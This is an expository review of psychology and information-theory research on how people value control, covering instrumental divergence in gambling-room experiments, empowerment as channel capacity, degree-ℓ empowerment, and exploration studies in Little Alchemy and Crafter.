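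In 12 blocks, the two rooms differed in divergence but not in expected value. Blue and green tokens were worth $2 each and red ones $1, so every machine paid $1.70 on average. Outcome entropy was 0.88 bits for every machine, so a preference for predictable machines couldn't affect the choice. Students chose the high-divergence room more often than chance, by about one standard deviation (p < 0.001), and earned about the same in both kinds of room. In an earlier version of the experiment with 20 students (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2015, *The Role of Outcome Divergence in Goal-Directed Choice*), students chose the high-divergence room 66% of the time.

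But a room with two different machines also produces three colours of token, while one with two identical machines produces only two, so people might prefer the first room simply for its variety. In their second experiment, with another 24 students, Mistry and Liljeholm offered a "self-play" room, where the student chose between the machines, and an "auto-play" room, where a computer alternated between them. Alternating gives the student all three colours but no control, so the comparison separates control from variety.

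Students chose the high-divergence room more often when they could play it themselves than when the computer would play it (p = 0.025). They chose at chance between a high-divergence room played by the computer and a zero-divergence room, with two identical machines, that they would play themselves. Their preference for playing themselves over letting the computer play was stronger when both rooms had high divergence than when both had zero divergence (p = 0.039).

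In *The Influence of Schizotypal Traits on the Preference for High Instrumental Divergence*, Liljeholm, Mistry and Koh repeated the design in 2018 with 60 students and found evidence that the chance result did not come from a preference for variety and a preference for playing cancelling each other out. When both rooms had identical machines, students chose self-play no more often than chance, so they had no general preference for playing that could have hidden a liking for variety.

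### When the tokens change value

Mistry and Liljeholm changed the value of the tokens once every four blocks on average, always after students had committed to a room. They did this to imitate changing appetites, but it also gave the high-divergence room a financial advantage.

Suppose green tokens stay at $2, blue ones fall to $1 and red ones rise to $3. The green machines now pay $2.30 on average and the blue ones $1.60. A student in a room with one of each can switch to the green machine. If both machines in her room are the same, she can't switch to a better one, and she didn't know which kind would pay more when she chose the room.

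| Room chosen before the change | Student plays | Computer plays |
|---|---|---|
| Two different machines | $2.30 | $1.95 |
| Two identical machines | $2.30 or $1.60 ($1.95 on average) | $2.30 or $1.60 ($1.95 on average) |

Students preferred the high-divergence room with self-play, the only combination that offers the extra 35 cents a turn. The self-play comparison rules out variety as the explanation, but a student who cared only about money and expected the token values to change could have made the same choice. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if the values had stayed fixed.

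The same arithmetic casts doubt on their claim that students gave up money for divergence. In some blocks, the identical machines both paid $2.30, while the two different machines paid $1.95 on average. Students showed no clear preference between these rooms, which the researchers took as a sign that students were weighing divergence against money. But a student who always played the better machine would earn $2.30 in either room, so money alone would give them no reason to prefer one.

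When the identical machines paid $1.60 each, the high-divergence room was worth up to 70 cents more per turn, and students strongly preferred it. Liljeholm and colleagues found a similar asymmetry under self-play and called it a trade-off between money and agency. The asymmetry disappeared under auto-play, where participants cannot pick the better machine.

But not everyone seems to have reasoned this way. In the 2015 version, students chose the high-divergence room in only 33% of the blocks where its average payoff was lower. Some may have compared averages, or liked a room where they couldn't pick the wrong machine.

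### Adding divergence to money

In 2020, Norton and Liljeholm, in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments*, fitted a model in which divergence acts as an extra reward. The value of a room is

value = Σₘ Σₒ p(o|m) $(o) + w × ID,

where p(o|m) is the chance that machine *m* gives token *o*, and $(o) is what the token is worth. The weight *w*, which varied from person to person between 0 and 1, is how much someone values divergence. With a weight of 0.5, the 0.7 bits of a high-divergence room would add 35 cents to the room's value.

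The researchers compared this model with two based only on money. One used what the machines paid on average, and the other took into account how often each participant had picked the better-paying machine. The 26 participants chose rooms while lying in a brain scanner and received what they won in one randomly chosen round, up to $15.

Each model's score penalises extra parameters, and lower is better. In rounds that offered a high-divergence room with self-play, the divergence model averaged 18.7, compared with 22.3 for the first money-only model and 21.1 for the second. In the other rounds, where no room offered divergence that a player could use, the first money-only model did slightly better than the divergence model (35.2 against 36.3). Differences between rooms in the divergence model's combined value also predicted brain activity better than differences in average payoff did, both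 in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, which is associated with exploration, and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is associated with value.

The second money-only model makes a fair attempt to account for the advantage of picking the better machine. But both money-only models assumed that tokens would keep their value from the previous round, although the values changed every three rounds on average. Under these models, a person who planned for such changes would appear to value divergence for itself. The choices on which the divergence model did better also numbered only 14 or 18 per participant.

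### Planning for changing payoffs

Liljeholm (2022), in *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization*, tested the two explanations against each other. The 120 online participants saw each machine's chances as a pie chart, so they didn't have to memorise them. The colours' values changed every round and were sometimes negative, and participants learned them only after choosing a room.

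All three of Liljeholm's models learned from past payoffs and included a preference for self-play. One had no other term. Another added a weight on divergence, as Norton and Liljeholm had done. The third estimated future payoffs by letting each colour take any value from −$3 to $3, calculating what the best machine would pay for each set of values, and averaging the results.

The four rooms show how planning differs from divergence. Suppose each outcome is equally likely to be a gain or a loss of €1, independently of the others, and the agent learns which before pressing. In Room A, she can gain €1 unless both outcomes are losses, which happens a quarter of the time, so the room is worth (3 × €1 − €1) / 4, or 50 cents.

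| Room | Divergence | Value to a planner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 50 cents |
| B | 0 bits | 0 cents |
| C | 1 bit | 37.5 cents |
| D | 0.92 bits | 50 cents |

The planner doesn't mind the duplicate button in Room D, and she values Room C less than Room A because each button in Room C may give her the worse of its two outcomes.

The planning model fitted people's choices better than the other two. The gap was largest for the model with divergence, although the penalty for its extra parameter may explain part of it. The same increase in divergence also attracted participants more when it let them avoid one colour completely than when both rooms already allowed this (p = 0.018), a difference that divergence alone can't explain. This effect was significant only with self-play. Liljeholm concluded that people use divergence in planning and don't find it rewarding in itself, which reversed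 her group's earlier interpretation.

Experience in the task can't easily explain the preference, since the rooms with the most divergence paid slightly less than those with none. Participants may instead have brought a general expectation that things change. But the planning model did not predict that they would avoid rooms with identical machines even when the computer played. Liljeholm suggests that they disliked those rooms' slightly higher entropy or the fact that the machines were the same.

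Differences between people provide some evidence that sensitivity to money doesn't fully explain the preference for high divergence. In the 2018 experiment, students with more introvertive anhedonia, a tendency to take little pleasure in things and other people, had a weaker preference for high divergence with self-play (r = −0.33), but cared about higher payoffs as much as others did. People who reported more unusual experiences, such as odd perceptions, also had a weaker preference for high divergence, in that experiment (r = −0.29) and in Liljeholm's online one (r = −0.28). These people may value control less, or they may plan less for changes in the tokens.

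### How much the evidence can bear

All six experiments came from the same laboratory, and five of them tested between 20 and 60 students at one university. Several key comparisons had p-values between 0.02 and 0.04, which can easily occur by chance in samples this small. In the largest experiment, people chose the room with more divergence 58% of the time under self-play and 54% under auto-play. This gap is small, though the rooms in that experiment differed less, with a maximum divergence of about 0.29 bits compared with 0.7 in the earlier ones.

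A more basic weakness is that the measure ignores whether anybody could want the outcomes. The rat that couldn't stop the shocks could still work a light, a bell and a food tray. If it has one reliable lever for each, its divergence is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The master rat, which can end a shock or let it continue, has only 1 bit.

Liljeholm deliberately defines divergence by what outcomes look like, not by how desirable they are. Desires change, so a measure based on current ones would miss control that an agent may need later. This is a good reason to count control over water for someone who isn't thirsty, but not control over a light that a rat will never care about. In the gambling rooms, every colour could become valuable, so the experiments can't show whether people also value control over outcomes that will never be valuable.

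The measure also depends on which outcomes count as different. Blue and green tokens that are both worth $2 count as two outcomes, but a player who thought of both as "$2" would see no difference between the machines. Liljeholm acknowledges that her account takes the agent's representation of actions and outcomes as given.

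## Empowerment: how many futures an agent can bring about

Any measure of how much outcomes differ needs a rule for which outcomes count as different. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) count outcomes as different if the agent can tell them apart with its own sensors. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two such outcomes has two futures to choose from. They defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings.

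### Channels and their capacity

These terms come from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. A channel carries signals from a sender to a receiver, possibly with errors. The probabilities p(y|x), the chance that the receiver gets signal *y* when the sender sends *x*, fully describe a channel.

Suppose the woman with the coin and the screen wants to send her friend answers to yes-or-no questions, with heads for yes and tails for no. On a steady table, each coin delivers one answer, or 1 bit. On the wobbly table, where one coin in ten flips over, each coin carries about 0.53 bits. She can still send a long message almost without error by building in enough repetition, but 50 answers will take at least about 94 coins.

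Capacity is the most information that one use of the channel can carry on average:

C = max I(X;Y),

where the maximum is over every way of dividing the sender's use among the available signals. An even split is best for the coin, because heads and tails are equally reliable. It isn't best for a lopsided pair of buttons, one of which always leads to outcome 1 while the other leads to outcome 1 or 2 at even odds. If an agent presses the two equally often, the outcome carries 0.31 bits about which button it pressed. If it presses the erratic button only 40% of the time, the figure rises to 0.32 bits, and no other mix does better.

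For empowerment, the agent's actions are the signals sent and its later sensor readings are the signals received:

E = max Σₐ Σₛ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / P(s)].

Here p(a) is how often the agent takes action *a*, P(s) is the overall probability of reading *s* given those frequencies, and the maximum is over all possible p(a). If every p(a) is fixed at 1/n, the formula gives instrumental divergence.

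*Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) equates empowerment with the maximum transfer entropy. Transfer entropy measures the control an agent is exercising, and its maximum is the control the agent could exercise from its present state. Taking the maximum removes the effect of the agent's habits, such as always laying a coin heads up.

Klyubin and colleagues also point out that capacity is causal in a way that mutual information is not, because it assumes that the sender can set the signal freely. If the man whose aching knee makes him bring in the washing before it rains instead chose freely whether to bring it in, rain would be equally likely either way, so his empowerment over the rain is zero. But he will calculate 1 bit if he takes the probabilities from his past record, in which rain followed every time he brought in the washing.

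### Buttons that do the same thing

| Room | Best mix of buttons | Empowerment | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half each | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B | Any | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| C | Half each | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| D | Half on the odd one out, half shared by the two duplicates | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |

The two measures differ only for Room D, where the duplicate button doesn't reduce the agent's empowerment because the two duplicates count as one button in the best mix. Klyubin and colleagues explain more generally that if many courses of action lead to only two distinct results, the agent can think of them as two "meta-actions".

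The gap between the measures can be much larger. In a room where 99 buttons lead to outcome 1 and one button leads to outcome 2, divergence is 0.08 bits and empowerment is still 1 bit. Divergence reasonably describes the control of someone who presses at random, because she would almost never see outcome 2. Empowerment describes the control of someone who knows what each button does, so it overstates the control of the students who had to pick A or B blindly.

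Klyubin and colleagues suggest calculating capacity with an algorithm that Richard Blahut published in 1972. It starts with equal weights on all the actions and scores each action by how much its outcome probabilities differ from the weighted average across actions. The score is the logarithm from the divergence formula, averaged over the action's outcomes. The algorithm then multiplies each weight by 2 to the power of the score, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and repeats from the scoring step.

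In Room D, the scores start at 0.585 for each duplicate and 1.585 for the other button. Multiplying each button's weight by 2 raised to its score, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1, changes them from a third each to ¼, ¼ and ½. Every button then scores exactly 1, so the weights stop changing and the capacity is 1 bit. The weights for the lopsided pair take many more rounds to settle at 60% and 40%.

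### Looking several steps ahead

A single action rarely has much effect, so Klyubin and colleagues define *n*-step empowerment, in which the signal sent is a sequence of *n* actions and the signal received is the sensor reading at the end. If actions have deterministic effects and the agent can see where it is, *n*-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of places the agent could be in after *n* steps.

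A simple example is a flat with nine squares. A one-square passage connects two halls, and each hall also opens onto three cupboards. A person can move one square at a time or stay where she is.

| Starting square | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | **2.32 bits** (5 squares) | 2.58 (6) | **3.17** (9) | 3.17 (9) |
| Passage | 1.58 (3) | **3.17** (9) | **3.17** (9) | 3.17 (9) |
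| Cupboard | 1.00 (2) | 2.32 (5) | 2.58 (6) | 3.17 (9) |

With a horizon of one step, empowerment is highest in the halls. With two steps, it is highest in the passage, which scores lower than either hall at one step but gives access to the whole flat in two. With four steps, a cupboard is as good as anywhere else. A short horizon misses places just beyond its reach, and a long one in a small world gives every place the same empowerment. The definition doesn't determine which horizon to use. In *Empowerment*, a review of the early work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) acknowledge that such choices can affect the result.

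Klyubin and colleagues mapped a maze of 100 squares in the same way. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits, which only distinguishes dead ends from crossings. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or from about 23 reachable squares to about 85. It was highest roughly where the average distance to all the other squares was shortest, so it identified the middle of the maze by travel distance, without the agent being given a destination.

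Empowerment can account for danger without a special rule. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that prefers states with high empowerment will therefore avoid dying. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) adds that such an agent should also avoid paths likely to narrow its options later.

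How early the agent starts avoiding traps depends on its horizon. Suppose it stands on an open grid next to a pit it can't climb out of. In one step, it can reach five positions, including the bottom of the pit, the same number as on open ground. In two steps, it can reach 12 positions instead of 13, because it can't get past the pit in a straight line. With a one-step horizon, the agent won't step into the pit, since it would have no empowerment there, but it has no reason to keep away from the edge.

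### What the agent can perceive

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the role of the senses with a box on an open grid. An agent that can move in four directions or stay put has 61 possible positions after five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. An immovable box slightly lowers the agent's empowerment nearby, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box is in the way. If the agent can push the box, its empowerment rises near the box, to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can now change the box's position as well as its own.

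But if the agent has no sensor for the pushable box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. It can still push the box, but its sensors don't register the change. Empowerment therefore measures only the control that an agent could notice. For example, a man gains no empowerment from a remote control that switches his neighbour's lights on and off without his knowing.

A more troublesome case is an agent with high empowerment but little influence over the world. Someone wearing video goggles that let him choose any of 1,000 pictures has nearly 10 bits of empowerment over what he sees, even if he is tied to a chair. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) deals with this by separating out the control over observations that comes from changing the state of the environment. Something like this distinction seems necessary if empowerment is to measure influence over the world, but drawing it requires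 a view from outside the agent of what is world and what is sensor, which Klyubin and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

### Computing empowerment in larger worlds

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, about 9.8 million of ten and about 30 billion of fifteen. Blahut's algorithm recalculates a weight for every sequence in every round, and it requires the probability of each sensor reading after each sequence.

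In a world without chance, checking every action sequence is wasteful. The 9.8 million ten-step sequences on an open grid end in only 221 different squares, which a program can find by working outwards one step at a time. This method still fails when the number of situations is itself enormous, as it is for an agent that can rearrange many objects.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* introduces an approximation of empowerment based on sparse sampling, which is much faster for worlds without chance and makes the agent's decisions somewhat random. Sampling can miss futures that few action sequences lead to. Only one of the 9.8 million sequences takes the agent ten squares to the left, so a few thousand random ones would almost certainly miss it, and the agent would underestimate how many futures it can bring about.

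Counting squares is not enough when actions have uncertain results, and it is impossible when positions vary continuously. Salge and colleagues described the continuous case as less developed and in need of fast approximations. Researchers have since trained neural networks to do part of the calculation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents an algorithm that trains an AI assistant to increase a person's empowerment. The algorithm did better than earlier methods on synthetic benchmarks and also works in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together. These results show that the approximation is useful to an assistant, but not that it is accurate.

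All of these methods also need a model of what actions do. An agent with a wrong model miscalculates its empowerment. Salge and colleagues call the calculated value the agent's approximation of its own empowerment, which corresponds to perceived control.

### Empowerment and goals

Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how their lives would go with and without it. Salge and colleagues suggest that people rely on a general preference for being prepared, and that empowerment is a way to measure preparedness.

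However, the formula, like the one for instrumental divergence, doesn't account for what anyone might want. A patient who loses access to a medicine but gains a phone with 50 ringtones counts as more empowered. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which analyses how advice from an AI system could reduce a person's control, uses empowerment only as a sanity check because the measure has no connection to reward. A fall in empowerment therefore doesn't show how far the person can still get what she values.

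When outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent with more empowerment can be less able to get the outcome it needs. The lopsided pair of buttons has 0.32 bits of empowerment. A wobbly pair, in which each button leads to its own outcome 80% of the time and to the other button's outcome 20% of the time, has 0.28 bits. If a coin toss decides whether the agent needs outcome 1 or outcome 2, and the agent learns the result before it presses, it succeeds 80% of the time with the wobbly pair. With the lopsided pair it averages 75%, because it always succeeds when it needs one outcome and succeeds half the time when it needs the other.

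This is because capacity is a limit for long messages, where the sender can make up for errors by using the channel many times, but an agent that needs something usually gets one press. When each action has only one possible result, the difference disappears, and the pair with more empowerment also gives a better chance of reaching a randomly chosen goal.

### Readiness for a goal not yet announced

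Modirshanechi and colleagues start from the goal instead of the channel. They define the sense of control as how ready an agent is to collect rewards "that have yet to be announced". In their model, the agent knows how its environment works, and no state carries a reward at first. At some point the agent learns of a randomly drawn goal and has one step to reach it. A state gives more control if it puts the agent in a better position to reach that goal.

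Which is better depends on what the agent is trying to maximise. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the four outcomes, and the agent then presses the best button for that goal.

| Room | Average chance of reaching the goal | Chance that it can be sure of reaching the goal | Chance that it has any hope of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 25% |
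| C | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The agent succeeds half the time in both Room A and Room C. In Room A, it knows whether it will succeed as soon as it hears the goal, while in Room C it has an even chance of reaching any goal. Someone who cares only about the average success rate has no reason to prefer either room, someone who wants guarantees will prefer Room A, and someone who always wants some chance of success will prefer Room C.

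Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that these three aims lead agents to value three different features of a state. Maximising the average reward favours states with more distinct actions. Maximising the chance of a guaranteed reward favours states where the agent can bring about more outcomes with certainty, and maximising the chance that a reward is possible favours states where more outcomes are possible. They also show that each earlier measure of control captures only one of these features, and that the measures differ in which one.

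They combine the three in a single measure, degree-ℓ empowerment. It starts from the reachability of each possible next state, which is the probability of getting there with the best action for the purpose:

pmax(s′|s) = maxₐ p(s′|s,a).

The measure then adjusts each reachability according to a parameter, ℓ, and combines the results across all possible next states. When ℓ is 1, the measure is equivalent to the average reward and amounts to counting distinct actions. An ℓ above 1 puts more emphasis on certainty, and an ℓ below 1 puts more on possibility.

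A simple function with this behavior raises each reachability to the power ℓ and adds the results. Room A has two outcomes, each with a reachability of 1, so it scores 2 whatever the value of ℓ. Room C has four outcomes, each with a reachability of ½.

| | ℓ = 0.5 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Room C | 2.83 | 2 | 1 |

Emphasizing possibility can make this function a poor measure of control. A room with a single button that leads to any of the four outcomes at random has four reachabilities of ¼, so with an ℓ of 0.5 it also scores 2. An agent with this ℓ would consider Room A no better than this one, where it has nothing to decide and reaches its goal a quarter of the time.

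### Choosing a room to collect gold

Modirshanechi and colleagues used virtual rooms laid out as 3×3 grids to test which kind of readiness people prefer. A gold coin would appear in one of the squares around the edge, each equally likely, and one of the room's actions might be able to collect it. The 12 rooms differed in how many actions they had and in how many places each action could lead to. On each of 132 trials, enough to compare every pair of rooms twice, 71 participants said which of two rooms they would rather be in.

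Participants didn't collect the gold themselves, and they knew that the experimenter would pick the best action in whichever room they chose. This removes complications from earlier experiments, where participants could prefer a room because it was easier to play or because they enjoyed pressing the buttons. It also removes the participant's own agency, and preferring a room where someone else is well placed to act for you is different from feeling in control.

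Degree-ℓ empowerment was the best model for 50 of the 71 participants and predicted over 80% of their choices. A plain count of the actions in each room was the best model for 17. A model that gave every room its own value was best for the remaining four, so their preferences followed neither rule. The 17 participants best described by the plain count resemble the students who felt as much control over four identical options as over two different ones.

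About two thirds of the 50 people had an ℓ below 1 and so leaned towards possibility, while the other third leaned towards certainty. A person who cared only about her average chance of getting the gold would have an ℓ of 1. None of the 50 did, although the researchers had checked that their method could detect it, so all of them apparently cared about something else as well.

Between two rooms like A and C, that preference doesn't reduce expected winnings, and ordinary risk aversion can't explain it, because the overall chance of winning one coin is the same in both. The uncertainty ends when the coin appears in Room A, but only after the action in Room C. People may like to stay hopeful until the last moment, or may overrate small chances, as gamblers are often said to do. Either would produce an ℓ below 1 without the person feeling more in control, and the experiment estimated ℓ from preferences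 between rooms, not ratings of control.

The personality data somewhat support the link with control. Participants filled in questionnaires about how well they tolerate uncertainty and about their locus of control, the kind of belief Mancinelli and colleagues measured after their driving game. Modirshanechi and colleagues reduced the answers to four underlying dimensions, one of which predicted ℓ with a correlation of 0.45 (p = 0.002). People who put more weight on their own actions tended to have a lower ℓ, and so to prefer possibility.

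That direction is a little surprising, because in the driving game players of this kind gave up the far goal and settled for the near one. Perhaps people who trust their own actions like to have many goals within reach but learn quickly when one is beyond them. One of the two correlations may also be due to chance, since both samples are small, and the dimension that predicted ℓ accounted for only 11% of the variation in the answers. The researchers say this relationship needs more data.

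*An integrative framework for the human sense of control* adds a second experiment, in which people prepared to avoid punishments instead of seeking rewards, and reports that the measure predicted their preferences in both experiments. Avoiding a punishment is a different problem from reaching a reward. If a punishment falls on one of the four outcomes at random, an agent in Room A or Room C can always avoid it by pressing a button that doesn't lead there, so someone who wants guarantees and someone who wants possibilities should both like the two rooms equally. Only Room B is dangerous, because every button there leads to outcome 1.

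## Empowerment in human exploration and play

The people who chose between rooms for collecting gold knew what every action in each room would do. Someone exploring a new place or game doesn't know this and has to guess what is worth trying. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, tested whether people in this position favour actions that will let them do more later. Their evidence comes mainly from 29,493 players of an online game.

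### Little Alchemy 2

A player of Little Alchemy 2 starts with four elements (water, fire, earth and air) and combines them two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. Each new element stays in the player's inventory. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (about one in 75) produce anything. Players earn no money and can stop whenever they like. Over three weeks in June 2019, they tried 4.7 million combinations. The average player tried 158 and ended up with 51 elements, and nine found all 720.

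Some elements are much more useful than others. Life and clay make a human, which combines with other elements to make 83 more, while life and space make an alien, which can make only a UFO. Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of distinct elements it can produce when combined with any other element, so a human scores 83 and an alien scores 1.

Players don't know these numbers, so the researchers had to estimate what a person might guess from the elements' names. They represented each name as a list of 300 numbers that a program had derived from a large body of text, mostly Wikipedia articles, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. One neural network used the numbers for two elements to estimate the chance that the pair would make anything. A second estimated what it would make. Both learned from part of the game's real list of combinations,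 and the researchers used their predictions only for pairs outside the training set. The value of a pair is then

value = P(success) × Σₑ P(e) × N(e),

where P(e) is the chance that the result is element *e*, and N(e) is the number of elements that *e* should lead to.

Suppose a player thinks one pair has a 40% chance of working and, if it works, a 70% chance of making a human and a 30% chance of making an alien. Its value is 0.4 × (0.7 × 83 + 0.3 × 1), or about 23. Another pair is 90% likely to work but can only make an alien, so its value is 0.9. Someone who cares only about making something new on this turn would choose the second pair.

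The networks' empowerment scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the true scores, partly because the networks learned from the game's own rules, which new players had not seen. Brändle and colleagues compared the networks' predictions with people's intuitions in a separate experiment and found a good match.

### What predicted players' choices

The main rival model assumes that people try elements they have used little. An element's uncertainty score is

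U = √(log T / (t + 1)),

where T is the number of combinations the player has tried and *t* is how many of them used that element. At any point in the game, an unused element scores three times as high as one that the player has used eight times.

To compare the models, the researchers paired each combination a player tried with a random one she could have tried instead, and measured how well each score predicted which of the two she chose. A mixture of empowerment and uncertainty predicted choices best, with coefficients of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. The uncertainty coefficient is hard to interpret because, in simulations, the method could not fully distinguish uncertainty-seeking from random choice.

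Players also tended to reuse elements they had just used, partly because the game leaves them on the screen after a failed attempt. But the tendency persisted in a version without that feature.

Expected success is a more serious alternative explanation, since a pair that makes nothing can't be empowering. In one analysis, Brändle and colleagues replaced the random pair with one that had the same result as the player's, so that both worked or both failed. In another, they kept ordinary random pairs but took the predicted chance of success into account.

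| Analysis of Little Alchemy 2 | Coefficient for empowerment |
|---|---|
| Alongside uncertainty | 0.38 |
| With recency added | 0.40 |
| Random pair matched for success | 0.08 |
| Alongside predicted chance of success | 0.12 |

The four analyses use slightly different versions of the empowerment score, so their coefficients aren't strictly comparable. Still, empowerment seems to predict much less once success is accounted for. All four results are statistically significant, but with millions of attempts almost any effect would be. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2022) released a preprint under the same title, and its abstract mentions only the drive to create empowering objects. The published abstract adds that players also try to produce successful outcomes.

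Two other results don't depend on the neural networks. Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it was empowering, a pattern that simulated random players didn't show. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making empowering elements, but less likely after a run of successes. The researchers suggest people like to "end on a high".

### The same game without meaning

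Brändle and colleagues then built two smaller games from an earlier edition of Little Alchemy. Tiny Alchemy kept the names and pictures. Tiny Pixels had the same combinations, but with scrambled pictures and made-up names such as "Vode" and "Phrime". About 100 people played each game, earning 10 cents for every element they found.

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Average combinations tried | 466 | 159 |
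| Average elements in inventory | 89 | 28 |
| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The effect of empowerment vanished without meaningful names, so the list of combinations can't have produced it alone, for example by making empowering elements easier to find by chance. Players of Tiny Pixels may have cared just as much about empowerment, but they could hardly pursue it, because a name like "Vode" doesn't suggest what the element might lead to.

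### Control or more discoveries

The number of elements that something leads to differs greatly from channel capacity. Capacity depends on what the player can do from her present situation, whereas the element "human" scores 83 even if she has almost none of the elements it needs to combine with. 83 results, each obtainable with certainty, amount to only about 6.4 bits, and doubling the number adds one bit.

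The count also doesn't measure whether the player can choose the result. This makes no difference in Little Alchemy, where each pair always gives the same result. But if the "human" element turned into one of 83 elements at random, whatever the player combined it with, "human" would still score 83, although its channel capacity would be zero. The game therefore can't show whether people want control over what they make or just a large variety of possible results.

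A player who wants to find as many elements as possible would also make the human first, because it leads to more discoveries. For that player, empowerment is simply a forecast of future success. Matching pairs for success controls only for the current turn, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. Players who expect more discoveries would probably keep playing after making a human. In the two small games, forecasting future success could also earn players money. With numbers like those of the original game, a human could lead to $8.30 in later payments and an alien to 10 cents.

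Liljeholm ran into the same problem with the gambling rooms, where planning for changing payoffs explained people's choices better than an extra reward for divergence. Here, an experimenter could tell players that their next combination is the last. A player who only wants discoveries would then have no reason to prefer making a human to making an alien, while one who values being able to do more might still prefer the human. However, a player might also choose the human just because she finds humans more interesting than aliens.

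Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies could explain the data too. Players might pursue specific goals, and one trying to make a solar cell would take a different path from one trying to make chicken soup. Their model also doesn't learn, so it predicts the same choices whether or not a player has noticed that metal combines with nearly everything.

### Children play differently

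In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, a later study with the same kind of game, Brändle, Kessler and colleagues (2024) found that children relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did, and that the gap narrowed with age. A follow-up experiment suggested that children differed from adults in their strategy rather than in their ideas about what combines with what.

"Uncertainty" may mean something different in other tasks. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* separated how new an option was from how uncertain its reward was. People of all ages preferred new options to the same degree. Adults tended to avoid uncertain rewards, while uncertainty did not affect children's choices. If the alchemy score, which counts how often a player has used an element, mainly measures novelty, then the two studies' results conflict on whether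 children seek novelty more than adults do. If it mainly measures uncertainty, both studies show that adults are less drawn to uncertainty than children are, but children may be indifferent to it rather than attracted.

Age differences bear on whether people learn to pursue empowerment. But an innate drive could still take years to appear in this game, since a child has to know a lot about the world to guess that a human will be more useful than an alien.

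### Twenty minutes in an open world

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) measured empowerment as channel capacity. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 and over play Crafter, a game that resembles Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. Players could gather materials, build tools and fight, with no score and no stated goal. The researchers measured their progress mostly by achievements, such as building a pickaxe.

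They also calculated three quantities from each player's record. Entropy measured how varied the player's situations were. Information gain counted how often a player had tried each action in each situation, with every repeat adding less. Empowerment was the channel capacity of each situation, based on the outcomes the player had seen her actions produce there, then summed over all the situations she had met.

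People with more entropy and more empowerment made more progress, but information gain was not consistently related to progress. In a version of the study presented at a workshop in 2023, all three measures had tracked progress. Information gain may have tracked it less well because a player can accumulate a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most actions do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking variety is more useful early on, and seeking control later.

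These correlations don't show what the players were trying to do. The game's achievements mark the meaningful changes a player can cause, so a player with more achievements will almost automatically have a higher empowerment total. Lidayan and colleagues also trained AI agents to play, rewarding one for reaching unfamiliar territory and another for achievements. Both ended with more empowerment than the children, although neither was rewarded for it. The researchers add that their results are sensitive to how they defined a situation.

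Goals may also matter. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough for their speech to be analysed, those who more often mentioned a goal, such as needing meat, unlocked more achievements (ρ = 0.8). The analysis was exploratory and the sample very small, but the result fits the idea that some players gain control while pursuing particular goals.

### Learning causes by seeking control

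The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik (2024), in *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain*, proposed that seeking empowerment and learning about causes support each other, which could explain why children look for things they can control before they know what is useful. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) develops this argument using a philosophical account of causation in which X causes Y if intervening to change X would systematically change Y. On this account, people who look for actions with varied and predictable effects will discover causes, and knowing those causes lets them bring about more outcomes.

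The argument concerns *gains* in empowerment, which a person can make by learning how the world already works or by changing it. For example, before anyone built a car, pressing a pedal did not make a carriage go faster. Building the car created both this causal relationship and a new means of control.

Infants seem to behave as the proposal implies. In studies from the 1970s, babies as young as three months kicked to move a mobile tied to their foot with a ribbon. In related studies, infants kept producing an effect even though they only glanced at it, and they smiled and cooed when they controlled it but not when it happened independently of them. A recent study found that infants alternated between kicking and lying still. Lying still means the mobile moves less, but it lets the baby see how much the mobile moves without kicking, which is needed to estimate ΔP.

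*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* reports an experiment designed to separate control from variety. 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults watched three machines with slots turn stars into stars of various sizes. On the first machine, every slot produced the same size. On the second, the big slot made big stars, the medium slot medium ones and the small slot small ones. The third produced sizes at random. If the slots are treated as actions, the second machine has an empowerment of 1.58 bits and the other two have none. The third machine's output is as varied as the second's, but the user can't choose the size.

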